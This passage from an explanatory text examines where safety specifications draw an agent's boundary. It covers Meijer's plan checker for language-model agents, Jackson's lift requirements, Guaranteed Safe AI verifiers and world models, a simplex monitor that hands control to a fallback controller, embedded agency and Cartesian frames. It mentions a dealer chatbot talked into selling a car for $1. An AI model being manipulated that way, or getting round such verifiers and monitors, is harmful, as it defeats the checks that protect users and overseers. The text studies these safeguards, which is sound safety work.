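A physical bound removes the need for assumptions about the software but still relies on assumptions about the world. In the four-variable model, it belongs with the output devices and nature, which are both outside the agent if the agent's output is the digital signal. This fits the interface view fairly well, since the programmer promises something about the commands and an engineer limits the damage that wrong commands can do.

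### Checking a software agent's actions before they run

The interface view applies today to software agents built on language models. Such an agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that make other software send a message, run code or pay a bill. A tool call exists as text before it takes effect, so another program can inspect it first.

In the talk *Return of the Theorem*, the programming language designer Meijer (2026) proposes that no agent should act until a checker has proved its plan safe. Instead of acting step by step, the agent writes its whole plan as a program in a simple logical language. A separate verifier checks the plan against formal rules, and only a plan that passes can run. One of Meijer's examples is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into selling a car for $1. The dealer's rules contain a price list and a floor price for each model. Both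 the rules and the plan amount to tables whose rows are combinations of customer, model and price, and the plan passes if the rules allow all its rows. To look for a row that the rules forbid, the verifier uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions.

The same search can check whether keystrokes could reach the web or whether a user could perform an action without permission. Meijer also wants the model to supply a proof along with its plan, because a proof is easier to check than to find. Nobody then has to trust the model. If a proof is bad, it fails the check, and the model tries again with little extra work.

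Rejecting bad plans works if doing nothing is always allowed, as it is for a chatbot that can decline a sale or a program that can leave the heater off. An aircraft's autopilot has no such option, so its specification must permit some command after every possible history. Otherwise, the checker will eventually reject everything the agent proposes.

Meijer calls the scheme watertight but reports no trials of it, and the claim holds only for the comparison between plan and rules. Somebody has to write the rules, and Meijer's design also translates the user's request into formal terms before the model starts work. If that translation is wrong, a plan can pass the check and still do something the user never asked for. The price list may also be out of date. Like a stuck relay, a payment service may malfunction and charge the customer twice for one approved call.

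## The case for specifying consequences in the world

If a payment service charges a customer twice for one approved call, the customer loses money even though the agent passed every check on its calls. Because of cases like this, some researchers want specifications to cover consequences. They accept that an agent can only send signals, but they think the theorem should be about the effects those signals are meant to have, and that the proof should include as much physics as that requires.

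### Where the lift stops

Jackson (1995) made the case in a conference talk, "The World and the Machine", which attributes the gap between software researchers and practitioners partly to a failure to balance concern for the machine with concern for the world. *Engineering and Software Engineering* says more bluntly that a system's purpose lies in the parts of the physical and human world it interacts with, so a software engineer is really working on behaviour outside the computer.

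In the 1997 paper on requirements, Jackson works through the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The control program can't move the car. It can set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. Getting from these signals to what the customer wants takes some facts about the lift:

- the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting in the upward direction;
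- the sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it;
- if the motor stops during a rise, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

The program starts the motor, waits for the sensor to come on, and stops the motor. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car normally travels another 8 inches, halting a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake lets it travel 11 inches instead, it halts 2.75 inches above the floor and passengers trip on the step, even though the program has sent exactly the signals its specification requires.

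Jackson writes the relation between the parts as

E, S ⊢ R,

where E describes the environment, S is the specification, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that R can be deduced from what stands on the left. Jackson wants a deduction and not just a true implication, because E ∧ S ⇒ R could be true thanks to some further fact about the lift that nobody wrote down. In a deduction, the 8 inches have to appear in E, where a maintenance engineer can find them and compare them with the brake.

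Stating a requirement in terms of the world can also show that no program could meet it with the existing equipment. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This is easy to formalize, but ordinary lift equipment doesn't detect who pressed which button or who got out. The customer needs different equipment, and an engineer who started from the available signals might never have discovered that.

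Jackson's (2004) slides, *Problem Structure and Dependable Architecture*, list four ways a project can go wrong. Its developers can misunderstand the requirement, rely on properties that the world doesn't have, specify the wrong behaviour at the interface, or make a mistake inside the machine. A proof that a program meets its interface specification catches only mistakes inside the machine. A proof that extends to the world also catches a wrong interface specification, such as one that stops a motor at the wrong sensor. Neither proof catches a misunderstood requirement or a false assumption about the world, such as that a worn brake will still hold.

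### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers now propose proofs about how advanced AI systems affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes the AI system's effects on its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. According to the paper, a proof without a world model can only relate inputs to outputs, whereas people often want it to relate inputs to outcomes.

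The AI system proposes an output, such as a heat command for the tank. The world model determines the range of water temperatures that could follow over the next minute. The verifier tries to prove that the whole range lies within the specification, and the output takes effect only if the proof succeeds. Meijer's checker also checks an agent's plan before the agent acts, but it uses rules about the plan itself rather than about what the plan would cause.

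Certificates vary in strength. The strongest is a proof that no violation is possible in the model. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, and an even weaker one is an estimate that is sure to approach such a limit if the computation runs long enough. All of these certificates apply only to the model. They don't show that the model matches the world or that the specification captures what people mean by harm. They also don't show how the AI system works inside, which Dalrymple and colleagues see as an advantage, because the system can be completely opaque as long as somebody can verify its outputs.

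They also argue that a specification about the world can be easier to write than one about an interface. For a self-driving car with a camera, an interface specification would have to state which of the possible arrangements of millions of pixels call for braking, and nobody knows how to write that down. The specification about the world, "the car never hits a pedestrian", is short and fairly clear. In the tank example, the interface specification was the simple one because a temperature reading already means something. With a camera image, the specification about the world is simpler, and the interface view has trouble producing any specification that a proof could use.

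The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The lowest level has no model, and assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data. Higher up are learned simulators, then probabilistic models that experts have audited, then models proved to be faithful simplifications of physical law. The top level also has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The rule against heating at a reading of 58 °C or above is such a specification. Advocates of specifying consequences therefore rank the interface view's guarantees highest, and turn to world models when no such guarantee would secure the outcome they want.

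### Proving things about moving water

A program changes its variables in steps, while water warms continuously, so a proof about both needs a language that can express both. The computer scientist André Platzer developed one in the late 2000s, called differential dynamic logic. Its programs can contain ordinary instructions, and they can also contain differential equations, which state how fast a quantity changes. The central formula is

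[α] P,

which means that the property P holds after every run of the program α. "Every run" matters because α can contain choices that the logic leaves open, such as which reading an imprecise sensor delivers.

For the tank, let T be the water's temperature, M its mass in kilograms, s the reading, h the command (1 for heat, 0 for no heat), p the net flow of heat into the water in kilowatts and t a clock in seconds. One round of the loop has three parts:

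- Read: s := ∗; ?(T − 1 ≤ s ≤ T + 1). The reading takes any value at all, and the test after the question mark then discards every run in which it is more than 1 °C out.
- Decide: if s < 58 then h := 1, else h := 0.
- Warm: p := ∗; ?(p ≤ 2h); t := 0; {T′ = p / (4.19 M), t′ = 1 & t ≤ 60}. The heat flow takes any value up to 2 kW during a heat command and up to zero otherwise, with negative values for heat that leaks out. The temperature then follows its differential equation for at most 60 seconds.

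The claim about the tank is

T < 59.3 ∧ M = 100 ⇒ [(Read; Decide; Warm)∗] T ≤ 60.

The star after the bracket means "repeat any number of times". Since the warming can stop at any moment up to 60 seconds, the claim covers every instant and not only the moments when the program takes a sample. (Holding p constant within a round is a simplification. The bound is the same if it varies.)

To prove a claim about a loop, we look for an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that each round preserves. Here the invariant is T < 59.3, which holds at the start by assumption and implies T ≤ 60. To show that each round preserves it, we solve the differential equation and find that a temperature starting at T₀ reaches T₀ + pt / (4.19 M) after t seconds. The rest repeats the earlier proof in a form that a computer can check line by line. Platzer's group built a program for this purpose, KeYmaera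 X, and researchers have used it on aircraft collision avoidance.

Many differential equations have no solution that anyone can write down, and for these the logic offers a way round. Take the 380-watt heater from the earlier discussion of physical limits, in a tank that loses 10 watts for each degree above a room at 20 °C. With 100 kg of water and the heater always on,

T′ = (0.38 − 0.01 (T − 20)) / 419.

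At T = 58 the right-hand side is zero, and above 58 it is negative, so a temperature that starts at or below 58 °C can't rise above 58 °C. We can prove this using only the direction of change at the limit, without calculating the temperature at any particular time.

The formula now includes every assumption the conclusion depends on, such as the sensor's accuracy, the heater's power and the mass. Including these assumptions doesn't make them true, so the theorem, like the earlier proof, doesn't cover the drained tank.

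### Bounds instead of exact values

Dickson objects that proofs of this sort are about simplified representations of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, accepts that models are never exact but argues that they don't need to be. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be entirely correct without predicting the exact temperature. Logicians call a model sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. Safety proofs need a sound model, but they can tolerate a good deal of incompleteness.

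The technical name for a suitable model is a sound over-approximation. Let F(x) be the set of states that could really follow state x in one step, and G(x) the set that the model allows. The model is sound if

F(x) ⊆ G(x) for every x,

so that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly other things too. By applying this step after step, one finds that any state the real system can reach is also a state that the model can reach. If no dangerous state is reachable in the model, none is reachable in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general version, in which the model can have a coarser set of states than the world and the steps can be probabilistic.

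The tank's model becomes sound for the plumber's purposes if the mass may lie anywhere between 20 and 100 kg. In the program above, one drops the premise M = 100 and adds the line M := ∗; ?(20 ≤ M ≤ 100) to each round. The proof must then work for every mass in the range. The fastest warming comes with 20 kg, at the 1.43 °C a minute found earlier. A switch-off reading of θ is safe if

θ + 1 + 1.43 ≤ 60,

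which puts θ at about 57.5 °C at most. With that setting, the program commands heat only when the water is below 58.5 °C, and a minute later the water is still below 59.94 °C. A tank that starts below 59.9 °C stays under its limit, and nobody has to know how much water is in it. The plumber can even drain it while the heater is on.

This lowers the highest safe setting by only about one degree, from about 58.7 °C for a tank that always holds 100 kg. The setting has to drop much further as the range widens. If the tank might hold as little as 5 kg, the highest safe setting is about 53 °C, and at 1 kg it is about 30 °C, which is too cool for a bath. If the tank might be empty, no setting is safe. A model in which anything can follow anything is sound, but we can't prove anything with it, so the modeller has to find bounds that are wide enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful.

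Replacing the range with its "worst" value is also a mistake, because a new requirement can change which value is worst. Suppose the owner also requires that water at 20 °C reach 55 °C within two and a half hours. The difficult case is now 100 kg, which takes just over two hours even without heat loss. The proof would also need a minimum for the heater's power, whereas the safety proof needed only a maximum.

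The range for the mass gives the possible values without their probabilities. Researchers call this non-determinism, and it requires the proof to hold in every possible case. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behaviour. Nobody can predict what a plumber will do, but a proof can cover everything the plumber might do to the water level. The post recommends models that use probabilities where there is a basis for them and non-determinism elsewhere.

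One of the post's own examples shows how easily a model that is good enough in practice can be mistaken for a sound one. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, and the hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Adding three springs to the model was enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the springs have no certified limit on their error, as the post acknowledges, so they couldn't be used to prove anything about where the ball goes.

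### Whether the difficulty has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small modern neural network has far too many weights to reason about formally. This second objection doesn't apply to the certificates in question, which concern a system's outputs in a model of the world and not its weights.

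The complaint about moving the problem is right about the tank. Before, the owner had to know that the tank holds 100 kg, and now somebody has to know that it holds at least 20 kg. The move still helps, because the second fact is much easier to ensure. An installer can fit the drain valve at a height that always leaves 20 kg behind. Threat modelling might well have suggested the same valve, but it wouldn't have given the figure of 57.5 °C or shown that the listed assumptions are enough.

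Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that any way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to prove a system safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means either. They add that an AI system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, people must be able to model it.

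This last argument is weak because an attacker needs only one working plan and can adjust it along the way, while the defender's model has to cover every plan.

The two sides can read the same proposal very differently, as they did with DNA synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds took one paper to be proposing that DNA synthesis machines prove each sequence safe for humans, which is far beyond present science. The post replies with an over-approximation, which is to check each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it is sound only if the check covers every way into a cell. In a comment under the post, Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, describes a more modest scheme in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine provably refuses all others.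 This scheme puts the specification at the interface and leaves the judgement about consequences to the board.

The objection is strongest where nobody can find useful bounds. The post concedes that the approach suits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. One commenter, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, complains that advocates talk about closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. They also call the proposal vaporware and ask for a demonstration. Another commenter agrees that compelling demonstrations didn't yet exist, but thinks the criticism is unfair less than a year after the paper appeared.

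### Short horizons and a controller to fall back on

Even a good model becomes less reliable over long periods. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given minute, the guarantee is 99.86% for a day but only about 59% for a year. Dickson expected guarantees about the physical world to last for short periods at best. According to the post, short periods can be enough if the system has something safe to fall back on.

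The post's example is the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler baseline controller. A monitor checks whether the baseline controller could still bring the system back to safety from where it will be a couple of steps ahead. If not, the baseline controller takes over. This works without a proof that the advanced controller is safe.

On the tank, the baseline controller leaves the heater off. When the advanced controller requests heat, the checker takes the temperature reading, adds 1 °C for the sensor and 1.43 °C for heating 20 kg for a minute, and allows the request if the total is at most 60 °C. The limit is still about 57.5 °C, but it now holds for any controller, including one that nobody understands.

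Somebody still has to prove the long-term claim that the baseline controller keeps the water safe for as long as necessary. For the tank this is easy, since water with no source of heat doesn't get hotter. It would be harder if the heating element stored heat. An element that still held 100 kJ when the current stopped would warm 20 kg of water by another 1.2 °C, and the checker would have to allow for that. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, a self-driving car at speed can't simply switch off, so its baseline controller has to bring it to a safe stop. Some actions leave no fallback; for example, no controller can recall a message once somebody has read it.

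### World models that agents learn

The tank's model came from a textbook formula and a range for one number. A robot in a busy warehouse has no such formula, so it would have to learn its world model from experience, and its designers would then need to measure the model's accuracy. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that a verifier should issue a certificate covering both whether the agent's behaviour satisfies the specification in the learned model and how closely that model matches the environment. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't report a working system, though it builds on earlier work on learning world models with measurable error.

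Delgrange gives the example of a robot that delivers packages and must not hit workers or other robots. After training mostly in the main corridor, it finds a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The route would pass a certification that covered only behaviour in the model, but would be marked as unverified if the certification also covered the model's accuracy.

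The measured error would also limit how far ahead the agent may plan. If a learned model of the tank is wrong by at most 0.05 °C a minute, its forecast for 14 minutes ahead is wrong by at most 0.7 °C, nearly the whole margin between 59.29 °C and the limit. After that, the program would need a new reading before relying on the model again.

Another method in the agenda, safe policy improvement, keeps a set of models that fit the data and accepts a change in behaviour only if it is an improvement in all of them. This resembles letting the mass range from 20 to 100 kg, except that the data determine the range. Delgrange acknowledges that existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general settings, and that current estimates of a model's error often assume that the agent keeps visiting the same situations.

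Delgrange suggests that a language model could write a small program describing surroundings the agent has never seen. A verifier would check the program against the specification and send it back with counterexamples. The verifier would catch contradictions between the two, but only further experience could show that the program was wrong about the warehouse. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies here in full. If a program learned a model of the tank over a winter with 100 kg of water, the model would have a very small measured error but would still predict a rise of 0.29 °C a minute on the day the plumber drained the tank. Without a level sensor, the program could not detect the change until the water was already warming too fast.

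## The case that the boundary is a choice of the modeller

A world model of the tank can include the water, the heater and the plumber but leave out the computer that runs the program. If the computer hangs on the wall beside the tank, a leaking pipe could drip on it. If the damp flipped a single bit in its memory, the threshold could change from 58 to 62 without any input through the sensor. Both views discussed so far exclude this event with the assumption that the computer runs the program as written.

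Researchers in agent foundations think this assumption hides much of what is hard about agents. A computer is made of the same kind of matter as the tank, and the world can act on it in as many ways. On this view, whoever describes an agent has to draw its boundary, because the world doesn't supply one.

### Two machines that exchange symbols

The online reference entry *Cartesian agent*, on Arbital, describes the usual way of assuming a boundary. The agent and the environment are two separate Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited memory. The environment machine computes symbols for what the agent senses, the agent machine computes symbols for what the agent does, and the two exchange nothing else. The name refers to Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

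The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. AIXI doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every program q that could be producing its observations and rewards. It gives each program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program that is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. If the agent takes actions a₁ … aₘ, the weight of a sequence of observations o and rewards r is

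Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every q for which U(q, a₁ … aₘ) = o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ,

where U is the machine that runs q. For each possible next action, AIXI works out the expected total reward up to step m, on the assumption that it will again pick the best action at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest total.

That assumption about later steps builds the boundary into the mathematics. A program q can describe a world in which the agent's actions stop having any effect, but not one in which the agent begins to choose badly, because the choosing happens outside q.

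Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, gives two examples of events that affect an agent other than through its inputs. A psychedelic mushroom changes how the person who eats it thinks, as well as what they see. An agent that drops an anvil on its own head destroys the part of itself that thinks. Neither can happen in a Cartesian world, where the environment can only send the agent information in a format that the agent reads. Damp on the circuit board could likewise change how the heating program computes, and a falling ceiling could destroy the computer it runs on.

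### Playing a game and living in a world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His head is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold an exact model of it, and she is made of parts that both she and the world can alter.

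Demski and Garrabrant call Emmy an embedded agent. They say such an agent lacks well-defined input and output channels, partly because a large enough world may contain copies of it. Suppose that 10,000 homes have identical tanks and run the same heating program. If the readings drop below 58 °C everywhere in the same minute, every copy turns on its heater and the electricity grid has to supply another 20 megawatts. Each copy switches on only 2 kW, but none could leave its heater off unless they all did, so one might equally say that the program switches on all 20 megawatts. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about two robots with the same code and experiences. Whether Emmy controls one or both depends on how she draws the boundary around herself.

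Choice is also hard to describe from the inside. A common way to judge an action A is to compute how likely a good result B is, given A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If Emmy's model of the world includes Emmy, it may imply that she won't take action A. Then P(A) is zero and the formula gives 0/0. Reasoning by logical proof has a related fault. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about the outcome of each choice. Given enough time to search, it takes the $5, because it can prove "if I take the $10, I get $0". The statement is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, and a false condition implies anything.

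Alexei has neither problem, because the game treats his button presses as free inputs. Avoiding these problems is a good reason to draw a boundary even if the world doesn't have one.

### An environment that computes the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) try to remove the boundary entirely, in two stages. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, while an outside machine still runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next code, and the environment determines the code it actually gets. With this change alone, no agent can be as good as every other agent in all environments. For any agent there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1. AIXI's environments can't do this because they have no access to AIXI's code.

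Next they remove the outside machine, so that the environment also performs the agent's computations. The value of a history is then

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

where the sum runs over every possible πₜ. Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, ρ is the probability that the environment produces that content, u is how good the history is, and γₜ is how much step t counts. The equation contains no actions and no observations. The only thing left to choose is π₁, the initial program, and its programmers choose it.

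Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, part of which forms a pattern they call its heart. The history scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns may come in from outside and destroy it, so a good starting square develops ways of avoiding them. After the first few steps, the heart may have drifted out of the original square, and the line between agent and surroundings may have blurred or vanished. Orseau and Ring say that πₜ can then be seen as a window onto whichever part of the world u uses to score the agent. Someone still has to choose that part, so the boundary still depends on how the modeller sets up the scoring.

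In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. A later paper, *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), derives more from a similar model, in which the agent is an automaton that the environment simulates within a finite part of its own state. The environment therefore always has more capacity than the agent, and the limits on what the agent can compute follow from its place in the world, without a separate rule.

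### When AIXI predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter take a smaller step away from the Cartesian picture. Many people had said that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, but few had proved anything about how it fails. The most direct repair, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as if the same laws produced both.

They test it on about the simplest environment there is, one that repeats the agent's last action back to it. In the tank example, this would be a sensor that reads 1 after a heat command and 0 after any other command. Joint AIXI can fail to learn even this environment. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct next observation keeps falling short of 1 by a fixed amount.

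The shortfall arises because Joint AIXI allows for the interaction ending, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to always add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. In the copying example, then, the missing probability goes to the possibility that there is no next observation, rather than to the wrong observation.

Wyeth and Hutter use a sequence of actions that an adversary might pick. Joint AIXI may never produce that sequence when it picks its own actions, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would behave well in ordinary environments. They also don't expect the rescaling to work where chance is involved, though they leave that question open.

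They treat the actions as adversarial because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. One remedy is a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about machines that can consult it. An AIXI-like agent with access to this oracle belongs to the same class as its environments and can have correct beliefs about a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, though it still assumes unlimited computation.

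*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and that predict their own actions along with what they will observe. Suppose two identical copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. An agent that regards its choice as separate from the world defects. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and cooperates. The rules and payoffs are the same for both kinds of agent, but they act differently because the embedded agent counts itself as part of the world it predicts.

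### Cartesian frames

Cartesian frames keep the boundary but treat it as something that a modeller adds to the world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of possible states of the environment, and · is a function

A × E → W

that gives the world a · e resulting from option a in environment e. One can write a frame as a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in every cell. The same W allows many frames. A company is one agent if the rows are its possible decisions, while in another frame the sales department is the agent and the rest of the company belongs to the environment.

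Let S be a set of worlds, such as those in which the water stays cool. S is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside S, and preventable if some row lies entirely outside it:

- S is ensurable if ∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E: a · e ∈ S;
- S is preventable if ∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E: a · e ∉ S.

The agent controls whether S happens if S is both. The order of ∃ and ∀ matters here as it does for realizability.

### The stuck relay in two frames

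Suppose the heater has power and only two worlds matter, one where it heats the water during the next minute and one where it doesn't. If the agent is the program alone, its options are its two commands, and the relay, which may work or stick on, belongs to the environment.

| | Relay works | Relay sticks on |
|---|---|---|
| Command heat | heating | heating |
| Command no heat | no heating | heating |

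The program can ensure heating, because the top row contains nothing else. It can't prevent heating, because both rows contain it. So the program can't control whether the heater runs.

Now let the agent be the program together with a working relay. Its options are to close or open the contacts, and the environment has just one relevant state.

| | Heater has power |
|---|---|
| Contacts closed | heating |
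| Contacts open | no heating |

In this frame heating is preventable, so the agent controls it. "The agent can prevent heating" is false in one table and true in the other, although both tables describe the same tank.

The word "working" matters because moving the relay inside the agent's boundary doesn't make it reliable. If the agent consists of the program and a relay that may stick, sticking is still something that happens to the agent, so the table still needs a column for it and heating is still not preventable. Listing "stick" and "don't stick" among the agent's options would make heating preventable in the table, but only by treating a mechanical fault as a decision. The answer changes when the column for a stuck relay is dropped, which an engineer has to justify by inspecting the relay or fitting a better one.

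The choice of worlds also matters, and Garrabrant and colleagues allow W to be finer or coarser depending on what the modeller wants to tell apart. If each world in the first table also records the command, the program does control one thing, whether it commands heat. The specification "never command heat at 58 °C or above" and the requirement "the water never exceeds 60 °C" can then both be sets of worlds in the same frame, and the modeller can ask which of them the program can ensure.

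The definition of a frame doesn't include inputs and outputs, so the theory has to derive them. Outputs correspond to what the agent controls, and inputs to properties it can observe. Observing a property means that for any two options a and b, the agent also has an option equivalent to "a if the property holds, otherwise b". If each option is a rule that assigns a command to every sensor reading, the program can observe whether the reading is below 58 °C, because any two rules can be combined into a third that follows the first for readings below 58 °C and the second for all others. It can't observe whether the water itself is below 58 °C, because the sensor's error allows the same reading on either side of that temperature, and no rule can treat the two cases differently.

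Frames can also show where control lies when several agents share it. Suppose two working relays are connected in series, and each has its own program. Either program can prevent heating by opening its relay's contacts, but neither can ensure it, because the other program may open its own relay. If the frame treats the pair as one agent, that agent can do both.

All of this assumes that the agent is free to choose any row, so frames don't solve Emmy's problem with 0/0. They describe what she could do, but they don't explain how a physical system that follows fixed laws can have options at all.

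### Agency relative to a frame

A frame specifies what an agent can do, but only once we have assumed that there is an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency also depends on the observer's commitments. They start from a common account on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that we cannot determine whether a system meets any of these conditions by looking at the system alone.

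The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or as an object the person is handling, depending on the activity. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables a causal model includes. A model of the tank that includes the reading and the command can represent the program as deciding something, but a model that only relates the weather to the electricity bill has no variable that could be the program's action.

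Any system that produces outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude these, an observer needs some principle about which goals are worth attributing, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion to ask whether talk of goals helps to explain the system. Whether a system adapts also depends on how the observer describes it. The heating program might count as adapting because it changes its command when the reading changes. But it always gives the same command for the same reading, so one might equally call it a fixed rule.

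Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the choice of commitments arbitrary, but the examples don't establish that. Attributing a goal to a working thermostat helps someone predict what it will do when a window opens, while nothing is gained by attributing one to the rock. That is a reason to prefer one commitment over another. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and mention explanatory power as a candidate.

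### How a value changes when the boundary moves

There is a mathematical result about one of these commitments, the boundary. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) examines Q\*, a function that much of reinforcement learning tries to estimate. Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less, if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Textbooks treat Q\* as a fixed property of the problem.

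Programs that learn to play video games usually shrink the screen image before they process it. A modeller can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, which then delivers small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones. The program does the same thing in both cases, but Q\* generally differs between them.

As a simple example, suppose the tank holds 20 kg of water on half of all days and 100 kg on the other half. A small processor receives the level and the temperature but passes only the temperature to the program. The reward is the rise in temperature during one minute of heating. If the processor belongs to the agent, the agent receives the level, and the reward for heating is 1.43 with 20 kg of water and 0.29 with 100 kg. If the processor belongs to the environment, the two states merge into one, in which the reward for heating averages 0.86 and looks random.

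In Jiang's own minimal example, two equally likely states pay 1 and 0, only one action is available, and the learner's single candidate for Q\* gives 0.5 to both. If the boundary lies where the states have already merged, the candidate is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If it lies where they are still distinct, the candidate has a mean squared error of 0.25, and the same kind of theorem guarantees only

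0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5.

A guarantee of −0.5 is worthless when no reward can be below zero. The learner earns 0.5 on average in both descriptions.

A mismatch of boundaries can also do practical harm. Jiang constructs a task that ends in one of two situations that an expert can tell apart but a learner can't. The expert always wins by choosing the last move to fit the situation. The learner would need to take earlier actions that improve its odds, but the expert never has a reason to take them. Demonstrations by a perfect expert can then be useless to the learner, because the expert is optimal for a boundary that the learner doesn't have.

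A fixed policy, meaning a complete rule for acting, has the same expected reward from the start of the task wherever the boundary is drawn, since one can measure that reward by running the policy many times and averaging the results. The optimal policy does change, because a boundary that lets in more information allows policies that the real program could never carry out. Jiang also shows that a theorem can avoid depending on the boundary if its assumptions mention states only through the learner's candidate functions, averaged over data that the system would naturally produce. In the example with two states, a theorem of this kind guarantees 0.5 under either description. Jiang doesn't want researchers to give up theorems that depend on the boundary, which are mathematically easier to work with, but anyone who uses one needs to know which boundary it assumes.

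### Several cuts in one system

A software agent built on a language model has several possible boundaries, which are easy to overlook because users meet the whole system as one product. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides such a system into three layers. The language model produces text, including requests to use tools. An orchestration layer, which is ordinary software, writes the model's prompts, stores its memory, checks permissions and controls when to retry or stop. Tools then carry out the approved requests. The paper's "cut" runs between the model and everything engineers have built around it, but one could draw the agent's boundary after any of the layers.

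| The agent is | Its inputs are | Its outputs are |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The text of the prompt | Text, including requests for tools |
| The model and the orchestration layer | The user's goal and the tools' results | Tool calls that have passed the checks |
| The model, the orchestration layer and the tools | Replies from websites, databases and devices | Messages sent, payments made, files changed |

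Suppose an agent has to pay a customer's bill exactly once. The bank always carries out a payment but sometimes loses the confirmation, and the orchestration layer repeats any call that gets no answer. If the agent is only the model, it can't ensure that the customer pays exactly once, because it can only choose whether to request the payment, and one request may lead to several payments. If the agent also includes the orchestration layer, and one of its options is not to repeat the call, it can ensure that outcome. An investigator who asks whether "the AI" could have avoided a double payment has to say whether "the AI" includes the orchestration layer.

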